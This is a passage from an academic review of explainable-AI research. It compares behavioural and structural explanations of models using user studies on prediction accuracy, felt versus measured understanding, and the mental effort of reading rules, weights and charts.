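Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, try to calculate how people will interpret an explanation. They propose that people first assume the AI will decide as they would. People then compare its explanation with the one they would have given for each possible output, and move towards the output whose explanation matches best. For an image x, a label c and a heatmap e, Bayes' rule gives the belief that the AI chose c:

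P(c | e, x) = p(e | c, x) P(c | x) / Σ p(e | c′, x) P(c′ | x)

The sum runs over all the labels. P(c | x) is what people expect without an explanation. p(e | c, x) is proportional to exp(−λ(1 − similarity)), where similarity compares the AI's heatmap with the one people would draw for c, and λ determines how quickly belief falls as the two diverge.

In an invented example, a photo shows a dog on a sofa, and people think there is an 80% chance that the AI labelled it "dog" rather than "sofa". The heatmap mostly covers the cushions. Its similarity to the map people would draw is 0.3 for "dog" and 0.8 for "sofa". If λ is 5, the heatmap multiplies the odds of "dog" by e^−2.5, or about 0.08. The odds fall from 4 to about 0.33, and the probability from 80% to 25%.

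In a preregistered test, participants guessed which of two labels a neural network had given to each of 89 images. Forty-one participants saw only the images, and another 46 also saw heatmaps. Without heatmaps, people guessed that the network had chosen the correct label 73% of the time, but it had done so for only 30 of the images (34%). Heatmaps made people's guesses about 14 percentage points more accurate when the network was wrong, but about 3 points less accurate when it was right. Accuracy was lower with heatmaps for 33 of the 89 images.

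The theory's predictions for individual images had a rank correlation of 0.86 with participants' actual accuracy. The correlation is this high partly because Yang and colleagues took people's starting beliefs from the group without heatmaps instead of predicting them. But the full theory predicted the answers significantly better than those starting beliefs alone.

The 73% doesn't prove that people project their own beliefs. The images were easy, so participants may have assumed that the network was competent. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) avoids this problem by using decisions with no correct answer. Its 300 participants made nine economic choices, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger, and then predicted what the language model GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. On average, people gave away 27 tokens and predicted that GPT-4o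 would give 32, but it gave 49.

More generous people also expected a more generous AI. For each extra token a person gave, their prediction rose by about 0.35 tokens, and the equivalent figures for all nine choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. People who had used AI more did not make better predictions. In a second experiment, 300 other people projected their preferences onto humans to a similar degree. Newer models may match people's average expectations more closely, but people who expect different choices from the same model can't all be right. The study supports only the first step of the theory, because participants saw no explanations.

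If people fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions, more explanations may not help. *Explanation Navigator* gave nine people a dashboard and then a chatbot with additional explanations of a credit model, but these didn't reliably correct their misreadings. A second chatbot first made clear what the current explanation couldn't show, then supplied one that could. In a study of 316 people, this chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

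Experience with AI also matters. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who had it were reluctant to change their answers, while those without it were easily persuaded to abandon a correct answer for a misleading suggestion.

### What an explanation is worth for a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) measures explanations by how much they improve a particular decision. A decision has possible actions a, possible states of the world s, and a score u(a, s) for each combination. For example, a loan officer can lend or refuse, and the applicant will repay or default. We can score a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

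The framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each state is, given some information V, and always chooses the best action. This decision-maker's average score is

R(V) = E[max over a of E(u(a, s) | V)]

R(∅) is the ideal decision-maker's score without any information about the individual case, and R(X) is its score with all of the applicant's data. R(H) is its score when given only the decision a human made without an explanation. B is the human's own average score.

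In an invented example, 60 of 100 loan applicants would repay, so lending to everyone gives 60 right decisions. The best possible use of the applicants' data would give 90. An officer who sees the data and the model's output, but no explanation, approves 50 of the 60 who would repay and refuses 25 of the 40 who would default, for a total of 75 right decisions. Someone who saw only these decisions could do no better than copy them, so R(H) is also 0.75. With explanations, the officer gets 79 right.

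| Quantity | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best achievable gain | R(X) − R(∅) | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| Part the officer doesn't already have | R(X) − R(H) | 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15 |
| Gain the officer actually realises | B with explanation − B without | 0.79 − 0.75 = 0.04 |

The improvement of 0.04 is about a quarter of what was still possible. If the officer had already been getting 89 right, an explanation could have added almost nothing.

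The first quantity depends only on the decision, not on the explanation. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal decision-maker who has the input and the output gains nothing from an explanation derived from them. Chen and colleagues' alien learns nothing about the task from an explanation either, because it knows too little. Explanations can improve decisions only for people who know something relevant but don't make full use of the information in front of them.

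### The same framework applied to different tasks

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two earlier studies with human participants. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with a model's help. Heatmaps of important words raised their accuracy by 0.10, and showing them similar reviews as examples raised it by 0.08. But heatmaps that highlighted words at random also raised it by 0.07, and the confidence intervals overlap. Perhaps any highlighting made people follow the model more often, which would have helped because they were poor at the task on their own. If so, the gain had little to do with what the explanations contained.

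In the second study, people judged whether reviews of books and beer were positive. Four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −0.02 and 0.01. Guo and colleagues calculate that the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own decisions didn't already reflect, and argue that the framework would have predicted the explanations' failure to help. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known. The calculation also requires grouping similar texts, so the estimates depend partly on the grouping.

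A third application tested structural explanations using a language model, Qwen3-14B, in place of people. Qwen3-14B had to judge whether another model's training data included toxic comments. The explanations listed up to five features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can label. Three features contained nearly all the information needed to decide, but even with five, accuracy rose by only 0.04.

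Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that one type of explanation, a language model's written reasons, had very different effects on different tasks. They first gave 27 people visual puzzles with a missing panel. Seeing the AI's answer made people more accurate, but seeing an explanation afterwards only made them more confident. In a second study with similar puzzles, most of the 100 participants had help from an AI that was right 60% of the time. Those who saw its answer did much better than those who didn't, but adding written reasons, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference.

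The results were very different on logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. The 20 people who saw its written reasons got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for the 20 who saw only its answers. People who saw explanations by human experts got 55.5%. The AI's reasons may have helped because readers could check them against the question itself. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the reasons for the puzzles and ChatGPT-5 wrote the ones for the logic questions, so the task wasn't the only difference.

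### Whether any general advantage remains

If everything depends on fit, we can learn little about loans from an experiment on hotel reviews. Researchers could also excuse any failed explanation afterwards by saying it didn't suit the people or the task. To avoid this, they have to measure beliefs or decisions in advance. Guo and colleagues suggest first recording what people decide without explanations, then choosing the explanations that would add most.

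Their framework also allows for a general ranking, known as the Blackwell order. One piece of information ranks above another if an ideal decision-maker would do at least as well with it in every possible decision. For example, anyone who learns that the model approves incomes from 50 to 54 also learns that it approves 50, so the interval ranks above the single counterfactual. But complete weights rank at least as high as any account of the model's outputs, because an ideal reader could derive all the outputs from them, however hard that would be for a person.

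Supporters of behavioural explanations could reply that Chen and colleagues' theorem limits what people can learn about errors, not about outputs. A fact about behaviour can also correct a projection directly. For example, people who expect GPT-4o to give away 32 tokens need only learn that it gives 49. Some content may work better in general. In the house-price study by Röber and colleagues, single counterfactuals didn't improve people's estimates as intervals did, though the study tested only one task. Still, Popowski and colleagues' criteria of availability and alignment depend on the audience, so even the leading theory of predictable behaviour is partly about fit.

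Supporters of structural explanations could reply that good intuitions are useless if people apply them to a false account of the model. For example, judges can't make up for what COMPAS leaves out if they don't know what that is. Decisions also change, and someone who knows how a model works may be able to answer questions that the explanation's writer didn't foresee. This advantage would hold across tasks, but only for people who can work out the answers from the mechanism.

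## Whether behavioural explanations help people predict a model

The three views lead to different expectations about forward simulation. If people mainly need to know what a model does, a good account of its behaviour should help them predict it, and seeing its weights should add little. If they need to know how it works, seeing the weights should help more. If fit with the person and task matters most, the same kind of explanation should help in some experiments and fail in others. The experiments so far, all with human participants rather than models standing in for them, mostly match this last pattern. But few compared a behavioural explanation with a structural one, so they test the first two views less directly than their titles suggest.

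### Counterfactuals as points and as intervals

In a 2026 study, Röber and colleagues randomly assigned 236 people to see single counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, Shapley scores or no explanation. The model was a random forest that predicted house prices from ten features, such as living area, garden size and year of construction. Each counterfactual showed changes that would have lowered the predicted price by €50,000.

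People first saw 20 houses, each with the model's price and an explanation, and estimated the true price. Their errors were smaller than the control group's by about 0.16 standard deviations with intervals, 0.12 with single counterfactuals and 0.10 with Shapley scores. Only the difference for intervals was statistically significant. No two types of explanation differed significantly from each other, although Röber and colleagues conclude that intervals are clearly superior. Their p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.30 for the benefit of intervals and −0.01 to 0.26 for the benefit of single counterfactuals. These ranges overlap almost entirely, so the study provides evidence that intervals help more than no explanation, but little evidence that they help more than single counterfactuals.

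People did a forward simulation test on the next 20 houses. They saw only the features, and estimated both the true price and the model's price before they learned the answers. The four groups did not differ significantly on either estimate. Seeing intervals had helped people judge a price they were shown, but it had not helped them predict the model's price.

This counts against the behaviour-only view, but the explanations were incomplete. The researchers never let a counterfactual change a house's location, energy efficiency or monument status, because owners can't easily change these. The counterfactuals therefore didn't show buyers how much a better postcode raises the model's price estimate.

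Counterfactuals did improve prediction in an earlier experiment. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, asked 127 people to predict whether an app would classify drinkers as over or under the legal driving limit. The app used a standard formula with five inputs: units of alcohol, body weight, gender, time spent drinking, and whether the person's stomach was full. Participants judged 40 cases, with feedback after each one, then judged 40 new cases without help.

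The groups differed only in the feedback they received. One group read counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another read causal explanations, for example that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. The control group learned only that he was over the limit.

| Feedback | Correct predictions | Difference from control | Approximate 95% interval |
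|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 4.6 points | 1 to 8 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 2.4 points | −1 to 6 |
| Result only | 59.0% | | |

The intervals are calculated from the standard deviations that Warren and colleagues report. Counterfactual explanations had a real but small benefit over no explanation, with fewer than four extra correct answers out of 80. The 2.2-point difference between counterfactual and causal explanations was not significant.

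A causal explanation of this kind isn't structural, since it contains nothing about the formula. It also has very little behavioural content, because it names a feature without entailing the app's output for anyone else. The counterfactual explanation entails exactly one more output. The experiment therefore modestly supports behavioural explanations over no explanation, but it isn't evidence for or against structural ones.

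People got better with practice, whichever explanation they read, at cases that depended on gender or a full stomach, but not at those that depended on units, weight or time. Gender had two possible values, while weight had 36 in these cases and time had 60. It is easy to remember that a full stomach helps, but much harder to apply "75 kg was too little for this person" to the next case. Many real counterfactuals, including those for loans, are about quantities like these.

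### Identical predictions with different weights on show

The largest study varied how much of a model's structure people could see while keeping its behaviour the same. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. The models were linear regressions that predicted New York City apartment prices. One used the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. The researchers chose the apartments so that the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all of them.

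Some people saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, whether or not the model used them. In the first two experiments, everyone who had a model's help first saw ten example apartments with the model's predictions and the actual prices. A behavioural explanation covering only these apartments would have been the same for every version of the model, so any difference between the groups that saw different versions came from the presentation.

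In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, participants guessed what the model would predict for ten new apartments. Those who could see the coefficients still had them on screen. Their average errors were:

| | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients predicted the model significantly more accurately than the other three groups (p < 0.001). The second experiment repeated the first with 750 new people and prices about a tenth as high, and the errors followed the same pattern. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues later reanalysed both experiments and found that people who saw eight coefficients were worse at predicting the model than everyone else.

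When the model had two features, seeing its weights reduced people's prediction error by over a third. This is probably the best evidence that structural information can help people predict a model. But seeing the weights didn't help when there were eight features, although anyone with a calculator could have used them to work out the exact prediction. This fits Popowski and colleagues' experiment with social media feeds, where people could predict only algorithms whose behaviour they could treat as a single idea.

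The two-feature formula, like a small decision tree, is also a behavioural explanation, because it shows directly how the predicted price changes with each bathroom. Nobody in the experiment read a sentence such as "An extra bathroom adds $350,000 to the prediction" without seeing the rest of the formula, so we can't tell from the result whether people benefited from seeing the mechanism or from learning what it does.

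### When visible weights hid a mistake

The last two apartments in each of these experiments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both models overpriced it because they added the full amount for every bathroom. The researchers had expected people who could see the coefficients to notice this and correct for it.

Instead, these people stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did (p = 0.003 in the first experiment). They also estimated the actual price of the other unusual apartment, which had one bedroom and two bathrooms, less accurately. People with no model did better on that apartment than any group that had one.

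Two further experiments suggest that the coefficients distracted people. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated each price themselves before they saw the model, and those with visible coefficients were no worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, 800 people saw a two-feature model, and some also got a message that highlighted unusual apartments. People with visible coefficients again corrected the model less, but the message eliminated this difference.

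Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the strange apartment. In the first two experiments, people may also have anchored on their own guess of the model's price, which was too high because they accurately predicted the model's overestimate. If so, a designer could keep the coefficients and add a warning.

On the ordinary apartments, people would have made smaller errors if they had accepted the model's predictions, but seeing its coefficients did not lead them to follow it more closely. For laypeople working with simple linear models, the study therefore suggests that structural information helps a little in predicting the model and does not help in using it well.

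### Useful and empty explanations

An explanation might make people pay more attention whatever its content. Shymanski, Brue and Sen tested this in *Beyond Satisfaction* (December 2025) by including explanations that conveyed nothing new. They asked 189 participants to choose the age at which hypothetical Americans should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension, to get the most money over their lifetimes. Participants saw each American's lifespan, marital status, current age and basic benefit. The best answers came from an online calculator.

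The three groups, of 63 people each, practised on ten scenarios and after each one learned the best ages to file. The first group got no explanations. The second got what the researchers call actionable explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to receive larger monthly payments. The third got empty ones, for example that filing at 70 would bring this person the most benefits in the long run. Everyone then completed ten new scenarios without explanations. The right answer was always the calculator's output, so the new scenarios in effect tested forward simulation.

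| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| Actionable | 2.52 years |
| None | 2.87 years |
| Empty | 3.05 years |

People with actionable explanations did significantly better than those with empty ones (p = 0.0025). Their advantage over people with no explanation was 0.35 years, which was not significant (p = 0.073). The reported statistics imply a 95% interval for this advantage from just below zero to about 0.7 years. However, people with actionable explanations did earn larger bonuses than those with none (p = 0.036). The bonus fell by a quarter of its maximum for each year of error and reached zero at four years, so larger errors were not penalised further.

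The content of an explanation therefore mattered, and a useful one probably helped a little. But the useful explanations combined a statement about the calculator's output with a reason for it. "People with long lifespans should file later" is close to a behaviour description, since readers can use it to predict which way the output will move for a whole group. "To increase their monthly payments" is a reason based on the rules of Social Security. Shymanski and colleagues did not test either part alone, so supporters of either the behavioural or the structural view could cite the result as evidence.

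### Earlier results on rules, examples and game-playing agents

In 2020, Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 predictions of two models' outputs from 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. Before they saw any explanations, participants predicted the first model's output correctly 63% of the time and the second model's 71% of the time.

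LIME's local linear models raised people's accuracy in predicting the income model by 11.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2.4 to 20.1. Prototypes, which show a similar stored case, raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, with an interval of 1.0 to 18.1. A series of edits that leads to a counterfactual, Anchors rules, and a combination of all four methods changed accuracy by between −2 and 7 points, none of them significantly.

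Hase and Bansal grouped the same answers by type of data and then by type of test, which gave 20 comparisons. We would expect about one to be significant by chance even if no method worked, so two significant results are weak evidence that any did. But the confidence intervals are so wide that some methods that seemed to fail could have raised accuracy by ten points. The study mainly shows that convincing explanations can have small effects. It did not include a purely structural explanation for comparison.

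One of their examples shows how a correct rule can fail to help. A review called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified it as positive. The Anchors rule consisted of that one word. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the model classified the review as negative. The rule covered only reviews that contained "bittersweet", so it did not apply to the altered one. After seeing explanations of various types, participants correctly predicted the new classification only 7 times out of 13.

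van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating XAI*, compared rules with examples. They asked 45 healthy people to imagine that they had diabetes and used a system that advised a higher or lower dose of insulin than usual. A rule gave the threshold at which the advice would change, such as a certain temperature. An example-based explanation described two similar past situations, one for each kind of advice. After 18 practice cases, people predicted the advice in 30 new situations without explanations, and named the factor that had decided it.

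Rules made people significantly better at naming the deciding factor, but neither rules nor examples made them significantly better at predicting the advice. This is surprising, because knowing which factor decides a case should make the result much easier to predict. The likely reason is that the advice was too intuitive. Even without explanations, people named the right factor nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. With only 45 people in three groups, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

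Several participants said they struggled to apply the explanations to new situations, and some wanted to know why a rule held. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations should convey the causes behind a system's behaviour. This conclusion would favour the structural view, but they did not test explanations that convey those causes.

Research on game-playing agents has come closer to comparing the two kinds of explanation. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) showed people clips of agents that had learned to play Pac-Man. Some clips came from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which selects varied situations where the choice of action matters most, and others were chosen to reflect how often situations arise in play. The researchers also added saliency maps to some clips, marking the parts of the screen that most influenced the agent's decision.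 They made these maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which depends on the network's layers and so adds some structural information.

People analysed the agents better with the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips and found the clips more satisfying. The saliency maps, which added information about the network, had mixed results, so the choice of which behaviour to show made a clearer difference than the maps did.

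*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) describes an experiment with maps that marked the objects behind a game-playing agent's decisions. People could match the maps to the right game scenes, but they predicted the agent's moves equally well from plain screenshots. The results varied a lot between scenes, and participants may have had too little training with the maps.

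In both studies, behavioural explanations did better than saliency maps. But a saliency map gives very little information for a structural explanation. It can show that a ghost affected the agent's move without showing whether the agent was fleeing from the ghost or chasing it.

### The gap between felt and measured understanding

People often feel that they understand a model better after an explanation, whether or not they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations improved how well people thought they understood a model, but had mixed effects on how well they did in tests.

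In the insulin experiment, people who read rules rated their understanding significantly higher than people without explanations, but they did not predict the advice significantly better. Across all participants, the correlation between self-rated understanding and correct predictions was −0.007. The sample was small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3, but a strong relationship is unlikely. Hase and Bansal had more data and also found no clear relationship. When participants rated an explanation 5 out of 7 instead of 4, the expected change in their accuracy was between about −3 and 5 percentage points.

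Satisfaction ratings are also a poor guide to whether explanations help people predict a model. In Warren and colleagues' study, participants who saw counterfactuals rated them significantly more satisfying than those who saw causal explanations did (an average of 27.8 out of 40 against 22.8), although the two groups predicted the app about equally well. The control group, which received no real explanations, rated its feedback 25.9, which was not significantly lower than the rating for counterfactuals.

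The three groups in Shymanski and colleagues' study did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with the practice session (p = 0.099). The two groups that received explanations were also equally satisfied with the AI agent that provided them, even though one group's explanations were empty. A designer relying on these ratings would have had no reason to replace the empty explanations with useful ones.

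Yet people who were more satisfied with the practice session made smaller errors in the test, with a correlation of −0.39. This seems to contradict the insulin experiment. The difference may be that people in the pension study saw their error and bonus after every test answer, and filled in the questionnaire after the test. One question was whether the practice had prepared them well for the test, which they could answer by remembering their scores. People in the insulin experiment never learned whether their predictions were right.

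People's sense of understanding and their measured understanding can rise together when an explanation helps a great deal, as they did in one study of an invented world. But a bank that wants to know whether applicants understand its loan model should ask them to predict a few decisions, because asking whether its explanatory letter was clear would mostly measure whether they liked it.

### Why the results conflict

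Besides the type of explanation, the experiments differ in how much each explanation covered and whether people could still see it when they made their predictions. The table compares them on both points.

| Study and explanation | What it covered | In view during prediction? | Effect on predicting the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues: intervals | One house | No | No significant difference |
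| Warren and colleagues: counterfactuals | One drinker | No | 4.6 points better |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: two coefficients | Whole model | Yes | Error $74,000 lower |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: eight coefficients | Whole model | Yes | Error $22,000 higher |
| Hase and Bansal: prototypes | One case | Only in counterfactual simulation | 9.5 points better when in view, 2.6 worse when not |
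| van der Waa and colleagues: rules | One factor in one decision | No | No significant difference |
| Shymanski and colleagues: actionable | A type of person | No | Error 0.35 years lower, not significant |

Some of the failures occur because people apply an explanation to cases it doesn't cover. Suppose the bank tells an applicant with an income of 45 and a debt of 20 that an income of 50 would have been enough. A reader who takes 50 to be the threshold will predict an approval for someone with an income of 60 and a debt of 35, but the model rejects this person because their income exceeds their debt by only 25. If the bank adds that the second person would have needed an income of 65, the reader has two points on the boundary and may notice that income exceeds debt by 30 in both. Most experiments leave people to infer this rule themselves, which is fairly easy with two features and a straight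 boundary but probably hopeless with ten features and a random forest.

Explanations with a wider scope don't always help people predict a model, as with the eight coefficients. An explanation has to cover the new case and still be simple enough to apply.

People may learn little from an explanation when its features are familiar. In the insulin experiment, people already had sensible ideas about alcohol, exercise and sleep. *Let's go to the Alien Zoo* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2023) removed this prior knowledge by using an invented world. People chose plants to feed a pack of creatures called Shubs, and a model determined how the pack grew. Everyone saw a summary of their past choices, and some also saw counterfactuals showing choices that would have worked better.

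In the first experiment, with 39 people, the pack's growth depended on a combination of three plants. Nobody in the control group had raised the pack above its minimum size by the twelfth and last round. The group given counterfactuals was significantly ahead from the ninth round. In the second experiment, with 43 different people and a simpler two-plant combination, the gap was significant from the fifth round.

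These effects are much larger than those for house prices or blood alcohol, but the task was also easier to help with, because people had to get a good result rather than predict the model's output, and a counterfactual nearly gives them the next thing to try. In the first experiment, though, people who had seen counterfactuals were also better at identifying which plants mattered, so they had learned more than what to try next.

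Familiarity can mislead people as well. Participants who couldn't see the apartment model's coefficients seem to have assumed that it would lower the price of a tiny apartment with three bathrooms, as a sensible buyer would, so their guesses of its prediction were too low. This looks like the projection that Yang and colleagues describe. One sentence explaining how the model treats bathrooms might have corrected it.

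The choice of control group can also affect whether an explanation appears to work. If Shymanski and colleagues had compared actionable explanations only with empty ones, they would have reported a clear benefit of 0.53 years. Compared with no explanation, the benefit was a third smaller and not significant. Hase and Bansal tested the same people before and after showing them explanations, but no group took both tests without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Practice probably had little effect, since accuracy hardly changed with several of the methods.

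In most of these experiments, even the "no explanation" group saw a series of inputs with the model's outputs, and such examples are themselves a behavioural explanation. These experiments therefore measured what counterfactuals, rules or weights add for people who have already seen examples, and they underestimate how much people learn from the model's behaviour overall.

The last difference is whether people could consult the explanation while making their predictions. In Hase and Bansal's forward simulation test, participants studied 16 explained examples and then predicted new cases from memory. Some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. In the counterfactual simulation test, the explanation stayed beside the case. Prototypes helped only in the counterfactual test, but the explanation there was also more relevant because it concerned the original version of the same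 case. Similarly, Röber and colleagues' intervals helped people only while the intervals were on the screen.

A test that hides the explanation measures what people have learned from it, while a test that shows it measures how well they can use it as a reference. A loan officer can keep a page of rules on the desk, so the second test is fairer for that job. An applicant who reads a refusal letter in March and applies again in October will rely mostly on memory, so the first test is fairer in that case.

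## Whether behavioural explanations take less mental effort

In the apartment-price study, seeing all eight coefficients didn't help people predict the model's output. An explanation can contain everything a reader needs and still take too much work to use. Supporters of behavioural explanations expect them to take less work because the reader doesn't have to follow a mechanism. The evidence for this is indirect. Experiments have identified features that slow readers down, and structural explanations often have more of them, but hardly any experiments have compared how much effort the two kinds of explanation take.

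### The price of a new concept

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured which kinds of complexity slowed people down the most. They invented a system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew. The recommendations were explained by a list of rules, such as which foods an alien wanted when it was raining and the alien was in a certain mood. People used the rules to predict a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether a change in circumstances would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the results of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions.

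| Addition to the rules | Extra time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0–1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each line's output | 1.6–2.4 seconds |
| One more concept | 5.9–6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9–1.9 seconds, not significant |

The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions. After a correction for multiple tests, the effects of lines and items were significant in only one version, but the effect of new concepts was significant in both.

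A "concept" here was a combination of conditions that came up more than once. The rules either spelled it out each time or named and defined it once, then used the name. In the loan model, the named version would be "The surplus is income minus debt. The model approves if the surplus is at least 30." The other version would be "The model approves if income minus debt is at least 30." People answered 8 to 13 seconds faster without the names, although Lage and colleagues had expected names to help.

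This matters for the comparison between behavioural and structural explanations, because a structural explanation usually has to name intermediate quantities, such as the hidden unit in the loan network, while a behavioural explanation can go straight from inputs to outputs. But the named versions in the experiment were also longer, by one line per concept, or three lines on average. At about a second per line, the added length would account for roughly three of the 8 to 13 seconds. People also met a new alien in every question, so they had little chance to get used to a name. A loan officer who talks about "surplus" every day would probably stop noticing the extra effort.

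None of these changes to the rules significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules probably slowed people down instead of causing more mistakes. In the experiments on length, people also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a changed circumstance than to predict a recommendation. The same rules can therefore take more effort to use for one purpose than for another.

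### Counting the parts of a chart

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to calculate the effort of reading a chart before anyone reads it. They worked with generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve and add up the heights of the curves to make a prediction. A model of house prices with 12 features has 12 graphs. A sparse linear model is simpler but usually less accurate. It keeps only some of the features and gives each a single multiplier, which a chart can show as a bar.

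Their measure counts the pieces that a reader has to take in. A curve has one more piece than it has turning points, so a curve that rises, falls and rises again has three. The total load is proportional to

(pieces of curve) + α × (straight lines) + β × (bars)

where α and β allow for differences between the kinds of piece. To estimate these, the researchers timed 305 people as they studied and memorised charts. On a logarithmic scale of time, each piece of curve added 0.039, each bar 0.048 and each straight line in its own graph 0.071. With natural logarithms, these are increases of about 4%, 5% and 7%. It is surprising that a straight line took longer than a piece of curve, but people may take in several pieces of a curve at once. The counts, together with a person's age and accuracy of recall, explained only about a third of the variation in reading time.

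The COGAM algorithm makes charts easier to read by smoothing curves, replacing them with bars or removing features. This sometimes reduces accuracy, but on two of four datasets the algorithm found models that were about as accurate as the full set of curves and had about the same cognitive load as the sparse model.

The researchers then showed 398 people one of three explanations of house prices: the full curves, the bars of a sparse model, or a COGAM mixture. People read the bars and the mixture significantly faster than the curves, and reproduced them better from memory. But when people could see the charts again and had to say how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another, those with the curves made the smallest errors and those with the bars the largest. A reader can find the change by comparing two heights on a curve, but has to multiply to get it from a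 bar.

Despite these differences, people's ratings of mental effort didn't vary significantly between the charts, perhaps because each person saw only one kind and had nothing to compare it with. The average rating was 5.77 out of 7. Ratings of how easy the charts were to understand did differ significantly, but Abdul and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which charts were easier. In their statistics, the bars and the mixture were rated easier to understand than the curves, but in their text they describe the bars as the hardest.

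### When an explanation does harm

In the worst case, people do worse with an explanation than without one. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, proposed a "cognitive window" outside which a machine's explanation won't help. It has two limits:

- If the explanation is too complex to learn, it does harm.
- If following it takes at least as much work as solving the problem without it, it brings no benefit.

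The measure of complexity is the number of possible rules a learner would have to search through. With m templates for rules, p basic concepts, at most j conditions in each clause and n clauses, this number is mⁿ × p^((1+j)n). The experiment had four templates, two concepts and at most two conditions per clause, so the number is 32ⁿ. That gives 1,024 possibilities for two clauses, about a million for four and about 34 billion for seven.

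The experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players occupied territories on three islands. A program had learned how to win and explained its moves in words and pictures. The main comparison involved 58 people who started with middling scores. Half saw the explanations, and the other half found out only which moves were right.

The explanations made no difference for wins in one move, where the program's rule took no less work than looking for the winning move. For wins in two moves, the rule was to make two pairs while the opponent has none, and people who read it did better than those who taught themselves (p = 0.028). The strategy for winning in three moves had seven clauses. People's scores on these positions fell after they read it (p = 0.005), perhaps because they remembered only part of it.

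This fits the theory, but it isn't an independent test of the limit on complexity, because Ai and colleagues estimated that limit partly from the same experiment. They concluded that online participants could manage two clauses and students four, based on how much of the strategy people could describe afterwards. Each group had only 29 people, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The experiment also measured how well people played, not how well they could predict the program. Still, the result is a useful warning that a complicated explanation may do harm as well as waste time.

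### Seven ways to read rules and weights

People read explanations in different ways, and they can choose an easier method if the full one takes too much effort. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) identified seven strategies among 24 students who thought aloud while using decision trees and linear weights.

Students used seven strategies. To predict an output from weights, some did approximate arithmetic, while others judged by eye which features were high and which way those features moved the output. Students who had a tree followed its branches. To change an output, students who had weights worked backwards, either by arithmetic or by intuition, and students who had a tree moved a value across one of its thresholds. The seventh strategy was to repeat an earlier change, whether or not it suited the new case.

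The researchers built these strategies into CoXAM, a computer model of a reader. CoXAM gives each strategy s a value

V(s) = U(s) − γT(s)

where U(s) is the chance of success, T(s) is the expected time and γ is how much a second matters to the reader. It assumes one second to read a number or label and two seconds for each mental calculation.

We can illustrate these kinds of mental effort with the loan model. Suppose the bank explains the model with a small surrogate tree that checks whether the debt is below 25. If it is, the tree approves incomes of 42 or more. Otherwise, it approves incomes of 67 or more. For an applicant with an income of 62 and a debt of 27, income minus debt is 35, so the real model approves.

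| Explanation | Steps | Numbers to read | Calculations | Time | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | 27 is not below 25, and 62 is below 67 | 4 | 0 | 4 s | Refuse (wrong) |
| Weights of the rule | 62 − 27 = 35, then 35 − 30 = 5 | 5 | 2 | 9 s | Approve |
| Hidden unit of the network | 62 − 27 = 35, 35 − 29 = 6, then max(0, 6) = 6 | 5 | 3 | 11 s | Approve |
| "Approves if income exceeds debt by at least 30" | 62 − 27 = 35 | 3 | 1 | 5 s | Approve |

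(The times leave out the final decision, which CoXAM calculates separately.)

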